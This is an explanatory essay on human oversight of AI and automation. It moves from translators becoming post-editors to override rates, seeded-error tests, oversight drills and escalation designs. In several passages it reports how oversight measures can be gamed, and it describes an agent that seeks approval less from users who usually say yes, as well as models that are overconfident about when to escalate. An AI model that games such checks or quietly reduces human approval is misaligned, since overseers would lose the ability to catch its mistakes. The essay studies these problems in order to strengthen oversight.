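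Kay gave three reasons to expect better results from this approach than from post-editing. The machine could direct the translator's attention to the places that most needed it. The translator could settle a question before one wrong guess by the machine led to several more. And the machine would store the translator's decision, whereas a post-editor who corrects a term on the first page has to correct it again on every later page.

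Kay wanted machines to take over parts of translation "gradually, almost imperceptibly", as they proved reliable. His proposal lets the translator decide how much to hand over, but does not guarantee that much work would be left for her. Kay (1997) still recommended dividing the task between people and machines instead of having the machine translate everything in one batch.

METEO, a Canadian system for translating weather bulletins, came close to his idea in one respect. It translated the sentences it could handle and left the rest in English for human translators (Melby, 1985, *Machine Translation vs. Translator Aids*). The translators never had to correct bad French, and Melby reports that they were "significantly happier". This worked because weather bulletins use few words and sentence patterns, so METEO could detect the sentences it couldn't translate.

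### Why post-editing won

Researchers later tested interactive translation, which is nearer to Kay's design. The translator writes the sentence and the machine keeps suggesting how to continue. Green, Wang and colleagues compared this method with post-editing in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (2014). They found that post-editing was faster but produced somewhat worse translations, though a client who pays by the word and cannot read the result will probably notice the speed before the drop in quality.

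Green, Heer and Manning reported the best-known experiment in favour of post-editing in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013). They hired 16 professional translators each for Arabic, French and German. Each translator translated some of 27 sentences from English Wikipedia unaided and post-edited Google Translate's version of the others. Post-editing was faster in all three languages, and raters who compared the translations in pairs preferred the post-edited ones.

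The translators also worked differently when post-editing. When they worked unaided, they studied the sentence, then typed, then revised. These phases merged when they post-edited. They typed less and paused for longer, and their translations ended up closer to the machine's. Green and colleagues describe post-editing as the more passive activity. Most translators still found the suggestions useful, while 15% said they were not.

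The experiment may have favoured the machine. Translators could not see the whole document or return to a sentence after submitting it, so they had little chance to work on qualities of the whole text, such as a consistent tone. The raters were crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time.

In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) looked for differences between post-edited and human translations that counting errors would miss. One of his measures was the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. In all six comparisons, this ratio was between 1.2% and 4.8% lower for post-edited texts than for human translations, and lower still for raw machine output. Post-editors restored some, but not all, of the variety the machine had removed. In five of the six comparisons, post-edited sentences were also closer in length to the source than human translations were.

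Some of these comparisons have flaws. In one dataset, volunteers translated from scratch while professionals did the post-editing. In another, the human translators had worked from a different language. The cleanest comparison, of Chinese news translated into English, showed the largest loss of variety, 4.8%.

Many readers don't mind such losses, at least if the translation costs less. Toral describes a 2009 study in which Lynne Bowker showed members of Canada's language minorities four versions of short government texts, along with the time and cost of producing each. Among English speakers, 87% chose a post-edited version and 8% the human translation. Among French speakers, 71% chose the human translation, but half of them were language professionals. Without the professionals, the figure was 56%.

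### Do machines now translate as well as people?

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters who scored individual sentences had rated its translations about as highly as those of professional translators.

Two groups of researchers soon challenged this. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the same machine and human translations and judge which conveyed the meaning better. The translators preferred the machine's version in 50% of cases when they saw one sentence at a time. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the machine's version in 37% of cases and the human version in 52%. Some errors, such as using different names for the same company, are visible only when sentences are read together.

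Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the test sentences had been translated into Chinese from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which made these sentences easier for the machine to translate back. When they used only text originally written in Chinese, human translators did better than the machine. Professional translators saw a bigger gap between the two than other raters did.

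These objections were right about the systems of 2018 but are much weaker now. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems on new texts. In part of this comparison, expert annotators mark every error and its severity in both the machine translations and a human translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected the results in *REBEAL*. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024.

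| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human translation | Share of its segments with at least one marked error |
|---|---|---|
| English to German (two human translations) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

The human translations were ordinary professional work, so the results don't mean that machines beat the best translators. The ranking covered three pairs of major languages, which is weak evidence about the thousands of languages with less text to learn from. It also doesn't measure how much a post-editor would have improved the winning systems' output, because no one post-edited it. But a client can no longer assume that an ordinary professional working unaided will make fewer errors than those systems.

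According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), WMT has since made its tests harder by using more complex texts and giving the systems whole documents. This addresses part of Läubli's objection. Specialised vocabulary remains a weakness. In a 2026 competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish, models were still well behind human experts at using the terms that experts had specified, according to *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), a summary from the German university FAU. The competition also included a post-editing task, which the models did without a person.

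### When a model chooses what the translator sees

Post-editing a good draft is slower than producing one by machine, because a person still has to read every sentence in both languages. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) lists more than thirty kinds of error to check for, from omissions to words that look alike in two languages but mean different things.

Quality estimation reduces the amount of text that post-editors have to read. A model predicts how good a translation is from the source sentence and the translation alone, without a human translation for reference. The client or agency sets a threshold. Segments (usually sentences) that score above it go straight to publication, and the rest go to a post-editor.

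If E is the number of mistakes in the draft, r the share of them that the model flags, and c the share of those that she corrects, the number left in the published text is

$$E\,(1 - r c)$$

Suppose a website has 2,000 segments and 100 mistakes. A quality estimation model flags 400 segments, which contain 70 of the mistakes, and the post-editor corrects 90% of those, leaving 37 on the website. If she had instead hurried through all 2,000 segments and corrected 60% of the mistakes, 40 would have been left. With quality estimation, she reads a fifth as many segments and leaves slightly fewer mistakes.

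However, 30 of the 37 remaining mistakes are in segments that nobody has read. Working more carefully can't help her find them, since even a perfect post-editor can correct no more than the share r. She also can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. If the agency halves the number of flagged segments to save money, she only sees a shorter list. She may also miss inconsistencies across the text, such as a product with two different names, if one of the names appears only in segments she never sees.

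Quality estimation is close to what Kay asked for, since the machine flags its doubtful cases and a person looks at only those. But in his design, the translator chose which kinds of decision the machine referred to her, and she could always look at the rest. With quality estimation, someone else sets the threshold and a model applies it. A post-editor who knows that a client's documents tend to have errors in the dosage tables cannot choose to check them unless the agency gives her the whole text and pays her for the time.

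The models also miss some kinds of error. Kim and colleagues replaced names in human reference translations with other names, then had automatic metrics score machine translations against these references. A good metric should give a lower score when the reference contains a wrong name, but the two most robust metrics gave a higher score in about a quarter of cases. The test did not apply to quality-estimation models, which do not use references, but the ones in the study are built on the same underlying networks as the metrics. A wrong name is easy to overlook because the sentence around it reads well.

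People disagree about which translations are wrong, so it is hard to say how well a quality-estimation model should do. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among human annotators. On some tasks, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so a model may be no worse a judge there than a second translator. But developers who train models on such inconsistent judgements have no firm standard to aim for.

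### Fewer jobs, lower rates and different work

Translators who complain about AI may mean that they have less work, that it pays less, or that they no longer enjoy it. These can happen separately. For example, a translator who charges 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day earns $250. If an agency then offers her 6 cents a word for post-editing, she has to post-edit about 4,200 words a day to earn the same amount. At 5,000 words she earns $300, even though her rate has fallen by 40%. At 3,500 words she earns $210.

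There can still be less work for translators. A 10,000-word manual used to take her four days and now takes two, so unless clients order twice as many words, some translators will have nothing to do. If quality estimation then leaves her only 2,000 words of the manual to edit, at 6 cents each, she earns $120 from a job that once paid $1,000. She would need more than eight such manuals to earn the same amount.

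The best evidence on jobs comes from a 2025 study by the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, who compared American local labour markets where people took up Google Translate to different degrees. Where its use grew by one percentage point more, translators' employment grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimate that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. This represents slower job growth, not mass layoffs. The areas may have differed in other ways that affected translators, and most of the period came before today's language models.

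The evidence on how language models have affected translators comes mostly from translators' own reports. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so these percentages may be too high for translators as a whole. They also don't distinguish lower rates from fewer commissions.

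The change in tasks is the clearest of the three. Machine Translate notes that "human translation" now often refers to post-editing, so a client can order a human translation and get a corrected machine draft. The translation researcher Moorkens says that many translators dislike revising and editing other people's text, and that machines make different kinds of errors from people. So a translator who earns as much as before may still feel that she has lost her profession.

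Book publishing long seemed an exception, but some publishers have begun to try machine translation. In November 2024, the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning said it would try AI translation into English for a few commercial novels, with their authors' consent. A year later, Amazon began offering automatic translation to authors who publish their own e-books. Many of these authors could never have paid a translator, so their books would otherwise have gone untranslated.

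Harlequin France, a romance publisher, is a case of replacement. In December 2025, French translators' groups reported that it was ending its work with dozens of translators, and that an outside company, Fluent Planet, would machine-translate the novels and have freelancers post-edit them. The publisher's parent, HarperCollins France, confirmed that it was running tests with the company but said that experienced translators were doing the work, using AI for part of it. The two sides disagree more about what to call the new job than about what it involves. HarperCollins France said it wanted to keep publishing many titles at a very low price.

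### What people still translate

Readers of literary translation pay partly for qualities that post-editing tends to remove. Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral compared versions of the same stories and found that unaided translators produced the most creative solutions, post-editors fewer, and the machine fewest. A post-editor sees a complete sentence before she has thought of her own. Literary translators also often own the copyright in their work and are named in the book, so readers and reviewers can hold them responsible for it. Translators of series romances that sell for a few euros have less protection against becoming post-editors.

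Humans still do legal and certified translation mainly because someone has to be accountable for it. Many countries require a sworn or certified translator to sign translations of documents such as birth certificates and court judgments. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. Such rules preserve a paid role, but a sworn translator can sign a machine draft after reading it for only a minute.

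Interpreters have kept more of their original work than translators have. A court interpreter hears accents, interruptions and half-finished sentences, and she can ask a witness to repeat or explain an answer. Listeners react at once to what she says, which leaves no time for post-editing. Phones and meeting software can already interpret casual conversations, where a misunderstanding usually matters little and the speakers can sort it out. In a courtroom or an operating theatre, a misunderstanding may go unnoticed until it has done harm.

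### How far translation is a guide to other work

Three features of translation made it unusually easy to turn translators into checkers. First, a client can get a machine translation for almost nothing and compare it with a translator's quote the same day. Second, many errors are tolerable because readers of a hotel website or software manual can usually work out what a clumsy sentence means. Third, many clients order a translation because they do not know the language, so they cannot tell an excellent translation from an adequate one and will choose by price and speed.

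Work that differs from translation in these respects should change more slowly. A hospital can't easily try two treatments on one patient and keep the better result, and it can't ignore a wrong diagnosis the way a reader ignores an odd phrase. Software buyers notice when a program crashes, even if they can't read its code.

The manager of a benefit office cannot easily tell a good decision from a plausible one without redoing the case, so she, like a buyer of translations, may choose by price and speed. But a wrongful refusal is much less tolerable than a clumsy sentence, at least for the family that goes without the money.

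Agencies made post-editing of machine drafts standard at a time when Green and colleagues described machine output as far below the work of skilled translators. By the time machines outranked ordinary professionals at WMT, many of those professionals had already spent years correcting drafts instead of writing their own.

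## Measuring whether human control is real

Post-editors and caseworkers who correct a machine's work leave a record of how often they changed it, and organisations often cite such records as proof that people are in charge. The override rate is how often people who approve a system's output change it. The intervention rate is the equivalent for people who monitor a system that is already acting, and measures how often they interrupt it or take over. Neither rate shows how many mistakes people missed or how many of their changes were mistakes.

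Suppose Ruth and Daniel each review the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions from an AI system that gets 900 right.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 40 | 80 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 60 | 20 |
| Right decisions at the end | 895 | 975 |

Daniel and Ruth both have an override rate of 8.5%, but Daniel's overrides add a net 75 right decisions, while Ruth's remove a net 5. A reviewer's contribution is the number of good changes minus the number of bad ones, and a manager cannot work that out from the override rate alone because it counts both kinds together.

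A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since it can come from an accurate system or a tired reviewer. Some software nevertheless treats approval as a sign of trust. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that checks in less often with people who usually say yes. For a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, it began carrying out low-risk plans without asking for approval, though it still checked in when there were signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files. The agent treats a programmer the same way whether she approves everything because the work is good or because she is tired.

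### Job centres and a child-protection hotline

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and about a third of people were placed in profile III, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal.

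Clerks at Polish job centres officially had the final say over a computer program's results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in early statistics, they overrode just under 1 in 100. By the clerks' own account, most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned their choice. These reasons suggest that the low override rate did not mean the program was nearly always right. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, studied the system in 2015 using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal. The government dropped the system in 2019 after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds, so no court decided whether the clerks' control had been real.

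Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode their system far more often. They decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. It marks the most worrying cases as "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate those.

For a time, a fault fed the program wrong information, so some families got the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether workers noticed. Workers overrode 34% of all flags for mandatory investigation and 43% of the flags caused by the fault.

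Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Of these investigated families, more than half of those with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the call and look up the original records, and that they had learned the job before the program arrived. It is unclear how workers who had always had the score would do. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the working program would have produced. It therefore shows that workers caught many effects of the fault, but not that their overrides improved on the program when it was working properly.

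### Drug warnings and driverless cars

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses as they prescribe. Overriding it means dismissing a warning rather than rejecting a recommendation. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Doctors can dismiss warnings as thoughtlessly as they can accept recommendations, especially if most of the warnings they see are useless, so a high override rate does not by itself show that they are in control.

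Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied whether prescribers in outpatient clinics were right to override alerts. The prescribers had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and the researchers judged roughly half of the overrides they examined appropriate. That share differed widely between two kinds of alert that were overridden at almost the same rate.

| Alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Unjustified overrides per 100 alerts |
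|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has an allergy | 77% | 92% | About 6 |
| Patient's kidneys call for a different drug or dose | 78% | 12% | About 69 |

A hospital that wanted a lower override rate could start by removing the allergy warnings that doctors rightly ignore. That would interrupt doctors less often and might help them notice the kidney warnings, but the hospital could only identify which warnings to remove by reviewing individual cases.

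Driverless-car companies have long published intervention rates because California required them to report "disengagements", when a safety driver takes over a test car or the software hands over control. These rates are a poor way to compare companies, which tested on different roads and had some discretion over what to report. In 2022, Cruise reported about one disengagement per 96,000 miles and Waymo one per 17,000, so Cruise's rate was less than a fifth of Waymo's. But in October 2023, a Cruise car without a driver struck a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked down, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits.

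A car that asks a remote employee for advice stays in self-driving mode, so disengagement figures don't count this kind of help. Cruise's chief executive said in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio suggests that most cars drive without help most of the time, but it doesn't show that the assistants could prevent a crash. They mainly answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, and Waymo says its software remains in control of the car and doesn't have to follow their suggestions.

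### More interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.

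Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from approving to monitoring. Anthropic takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign that they are still paying attention.

The same figures have less comforting explanations. A user who has turned off approval prompts can no longer reject an action by answering "no", so some of her objections will appear as interruptions even if she objects less often overall. Longer turns would also raise the rate. If, hypothetically, a new user's turns contain 10 actions and an experienced user's contain 30, a rise from 5% to 9% of turns is a fall from one interruption per 200 actions to one per 333. People who found the agent frustrating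 may also have given up long before their 750th session. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approval.

The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to go on alone. Such interruptions show that someone was present, but many have little to do with catching mistakes.

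Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as good news, as it does the rise among customers. Both readings may be right, but the intervention rate alone supports neither, because a higher rate can mean attentive users and a lower rate can mean a better agent.

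*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, based on developers who chose to publish logs of their work with coding agents. These users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. After the agent had finished, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. Anthropic had found that Claude paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, but in this dataset Claude asked questions in only about 3% of turns.

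Developers objected about equally often no matter how much of the code the agent wrote. But when the agent wrote nearly all of it, the finished changes introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent both contributed. The projects may have differed in other ways, and an automated scanner counted the flaws. Still, developers who object to nearly half of the agent's responses can miss a security flaw if their objections are about what the program does for its users.

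### Planting errors

To measure what a reviewer misses, an organisation needs some mistakes it already knows about. It can get these by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine then displays a message saying that the image was a test and whether the screener caught it. Her managers can see what share she catches and which objects she tends to overlook.

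A benefit office could occasionally replace a correct draft with one that misreads the file, and hold back the letter if the caseworker approves it. If she catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, and also finds 40 real ones, the office can estimate how many real ones there were:

$$\frac{40}{40/50} = 50$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors deliberately seeded in an AI's output, along with 40 real ones. If seeded errors are as easy to catch as real ones, there were about 50 real errors and she missed about 10. But if real errors are harder to catch and she found only 40% of them, there were 100 and she missed 60.

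The easiest way to cheat on a test that plants errors for reviewers to catch is to make the errors obvious. Reviewers can also learn to recognise the planted errors, for example because the same three keep coming back, or someone can warn them. In 2006, the Transportation Security Administration emailed American airport security officials that covert testing was under way and described the testers. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the office also has to count the correct decisions she rejects.

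Even when nobody cheats, a small test gives an imprecise estimate. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Planting more errors improves the estimate, but it also makes errors more common than they really are, which may keep reviewers unusually alert and raise their catch rate above what it would be without the tests.

Seeds also test only the step where someone plants them. Threat images, for example, test the person at the X-ray screen. Undercover tests cover the whole checkpoint, and in 2015 ABC News reported that investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The equivalent for a benefit office would be a fictitious applicant whose case goes through the whole process, including the appeal.

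Programmers also plant faults to test automated checks. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) asked coding agents to write tests, then disabled a security check in the program to see whether the new tests would detect the change. The experiment in which most of 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command used the same method on people. It planted one command per session, which was enough to measure the group but provides almost no information about any single tester.

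### Four other tests and how to cheat on them

Review time is easy to record, and harder cases should take longer. If a caseworker spends 30 seconds on a two-page file and the same time on a two-hundred-page file with conflicting medical reports, she can't be reading both. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report.

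An office can use review times to identify reviews too short for anyone to have read the file, but it can't tell from a longer time whether the reviewer read it. If the office sets a minimum of 5 minutes, a reviewer can leave the file open while she answers email. Comparing times across easy and hard cases makes reading more difficult to fake, unless she knows which cases the office considers hard.

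A more reliable test is to have someone else decide a sample of cases again from the original file, without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. For yes-or-no decisions, the office needs to redo only the 85 overridden cases to distinguish Ruth from Daniel. In the other 915, their answers match the system's, so neither of them changed the decision. At 40 minutes a case, redoing the 85 would take one caseworker about eight and a half days.

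To learn how many errors the reviewers missed, the office also has to sample decisions they accepted. A random 100 from each reviewer would contain about 7 errors for Ruth and 2 for Daniel. The result is unreliable if a manager chooses easy files or the second caseworker asks the same AI system for help. The second caseworker may also be wrong, so a disagreement should lead to a closer look at the file instead of an automatic mark against the reviewer.

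An office can also track what happens after a caseworker objects. If her supervisor reinstates most of the refusals she overturns, or the system issues the same refusal again the next month, her override had little effect beyond the record. A manager can inflate the share of objections that succeed by making it risky to object, because when only the boldest staff object, and only to blatant mistakes, nearly every objection succeeds. That figure would not have revealed the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors, so someone also has to ask staff about the objections they decided not to make.

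Monitors should be judged mainly on how long they take to stop the system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of AI agents, records that a user can pause or stop Claude Code at any time. This establishes that a control exists, but the delay should be measured from the first harmful action to the last, including the time needed to get permission and stop every copy. Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its runaway trading program. An office that sends 25 letters a minute would send 1,125 letters in that time.

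Offices can practise stopping an AI system with an unannounced drill on a copy of it. They can also make the result look misleadingly good by starting the clock when someone presses the stop button, telling staff when the drill will happen, or stopping only a single idle copy.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

None of these tests establishes how much control is enough or who is responsible when it fails. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) says the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argues that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions.

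| Condition | What it means for a caseworker | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the decision or its effects | Her supervisor routinely reverses her overrides |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case and the system to see what to do | She misses seeded errors that contradict the file |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the work and carry out what she decides | She catches errors in the morning but not in the afternoon |
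| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent harm | She approves refusals she doubts to avoid paperwork |

The conditions can conflict. Making a caseworker explain her decisions may encourage her to read more carefully. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let mistakes stand. An office could avoid this by asking her to explain a random sample of her approvals too.

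Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If so, an office that gives a caseworker 24 seconds per case can't fairly blame her for what she misses, since it has denied her the knowledge she needed. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each condition is required, because that depends on the setting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on these conditions with research on job design, and suggests that making the work satisfying could improve people's intentions.

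### Control without a person at the button

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written with autonomous weapons particularly in mind, proposes two conditions for a whole system, including its designers and managers, to be under human control. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and her own moral responsibility for its effects.

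On this view, a caseworker who approves every letter may add nothing to human control, and a system may be under control even if nobody watches it constantly. An office could test tracking by changing one fact in an old file. If the rules excuse a missed deadline because of a hospital stay, adding the stay should change the decision, but changing the applicant's surname should not. A system that passes such tests could still fail in a circumstance that nobody anticipated, which is one reason to keep people who can recognise such cases.

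Tracing responsibility is difficult when many people each control a small part. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention, Uber's poor supervision of its drivers, and the company's failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was the last person with a hand near the controls, but looking for those who understood the system and could have made it safer would also lead to Uber.

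### When a score amounts to a decision

European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee sign the result. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency.

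After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scoring worked but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held instead that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

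The ruling's test is what usually happens after the machine produces its result, whatever the official division of labour. It concerns the company that calculates the score. It does not ban scoring, since the law allows automated decisions in some circumstances, such as with a person's explicit consent. It also sets no percentage above which reliance counts as strong. The European Union's AI Act will separately require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, but not until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people.

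Without a percentage, a court has to look at how people use the scores they receive. A bank could show that its loan officers examine information the score leaves out, such as a new job, and that this sometimes changes the outcome. An override rate alone would be poor evidence, because the bank could raise it by telling officers to approve one low-scoring applicant in ten at random, which would involve no more judgement.

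## Designs that save human attention for the decisions that need it

Ten caseworkers with a combined 4,000 minutes a day can't judge 10,000 drafts, but they can give 8 minutes each to 500 of them. An office that budgets this attention has to decide where it prevents the most harm. Caseworkers could review the drafts most likely to be wrong, review a random sample, or work on the system's instructions instead of individual drafts.

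| Design | What goes in | What the person sees | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective escalation | Every case, with an estimate of the AI's chance of being right | The cases where review should help most | Her decisions on those cases and the AI's on the rest | The AI is confident and wrong |
| Approval of plans and limits | A goal, a method and a list of forbidden actions | The plan, before work starts | Many actions under one approval | Circumstances change afterwards |
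| Random sampling | Every case, with a known chance of selection | A few typical cases | An estimate of the error rate | The harmful case is not in the sample |
| AI-assisted review | A case and an AI's comments on it | Both together | Her decision, made faster or more accurately | She adopts the AI's view |
| AI engine, human steering | Competing AI answers to many questions | A few of the questions | The answers of the AIs that best match human judgement | The human judgements are too few, or come from an AI |

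### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Selective escalation means sending only some cases to a person, chosen by uncertainty or stakes. In machine learning, the usual method is learning to defer, in which a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to an expert. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. The simplest passes on a case when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Another also predicts the expert's mistakes, so the model can keep a hard case that the expert would probably find even harder.

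The threshold should depend on costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume that the person always decides correctly. If p is the AI's chance of being right, a review is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of her time:

$$(1-p) \times \text{cost of a mistake} > \text{cost of a review}$$

At the costs used earlier, $350 for a wrong benefit decision and $20 for a review, the office should review every draft with less than about a 94% chance of being right.

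Real reviewers make mistakes too. For the earlier caseworker who corrects 40% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones, the expected gain from a review is

$$\$350 \times \left[\,0.4\,(1-p) - 0.05\,p\,\right]$$

This exceeds $20 only when p is below about 76%. When more than 500 drafts qualify, the office can rank them by expected gain and work down the list until the day's minutes run out.

Reviewers who check only the drafts the AI is least confident about will miss the mistakes it makes with confidence. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 drafts contain a mistake, and 200 of those are among the 500 drafts with the lowest confidence. Perfect reviewers would correct all 200 by checking those drafts, but only about 25 by checking 500 at random. The other 300 mistakes would still go out unseen, as a translation error does when quality estimation fails to flag the sentence.

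*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies AI judges that accept confident verdicts and escalate doubtful ones. It concludes that an automated judge should never settle consequential decisions alone, because it can be confident and wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research showing that models used in medicine rarely decline to answer when declining matters clinically.

To test how well language models judge when to escalate, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and kind of case. They also differed greatly in caution. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when a prediction had a 53% chance of being right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated just as often when the chance was 91%. Newer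 models may do better, but size did not predict how readily a model escalated, so an office would have to measure it.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, and gave it more time to reason, it made the better choice 87% of the time instead of 65%. They also trained another model to calculate which choice was better, and it then chose almost perfectly. However, the prompt had told the model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, which an office rarely knows for a single case, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

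Even a good choice of cases can make the reviewer worse, because the reviewer may then see a very different mix of cases from the one that comes in. Models tend to refer to a human reviewer the kinds of case they have seen least. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods on a set of chest X-rays in which about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When set to refer about 10% of all scans, the methods referred 38% to 48% of the rarer ones.

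Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of images people see affects how well they classify them. They asked 226 people to label 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, one saw 90% smooth images, and one saw 10%. People did worse on whichever kind they saw most. They classified 62% of smooth images correctly when most images were smooth, 72% when the numbers were equal, and 79% when few were smooth. The mix clearly changed which images people got wrong, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

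People probably expected a more even mix. After a long run of "smooth", they became suspicious and switched to the other answer, often wrongly. Pesenti and colleagues treat this explanation as exploratory. The participants were also amateurs who received no feedback, so an experienced caseworker might cope better. But if her system escalates mostly refusals that should stand, she may start overturning some because it seems unlikely that so many are right. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which takes almost no effort.

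A notice that the AI declined to answer can do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who received such a notice missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no AI. An office could avoid this by mixing escalated files with ordinary ones and not telling the caseworker why each file was sent.

### Approving a plan instead of each action

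A caseworker can save more time by approving a plan that covers many decisions. Suppose an AI agent has 400 applications with missing documents. It proposes to write to each applicant, wait 14 days, and refuse anyone who has not replied. If she spends an hour reviewing this plan, she spends only 9 seconds per application. That is too little time to read each file, but the hour is enough for her to realize that 14 days is too short for someone waiting for hospital records.

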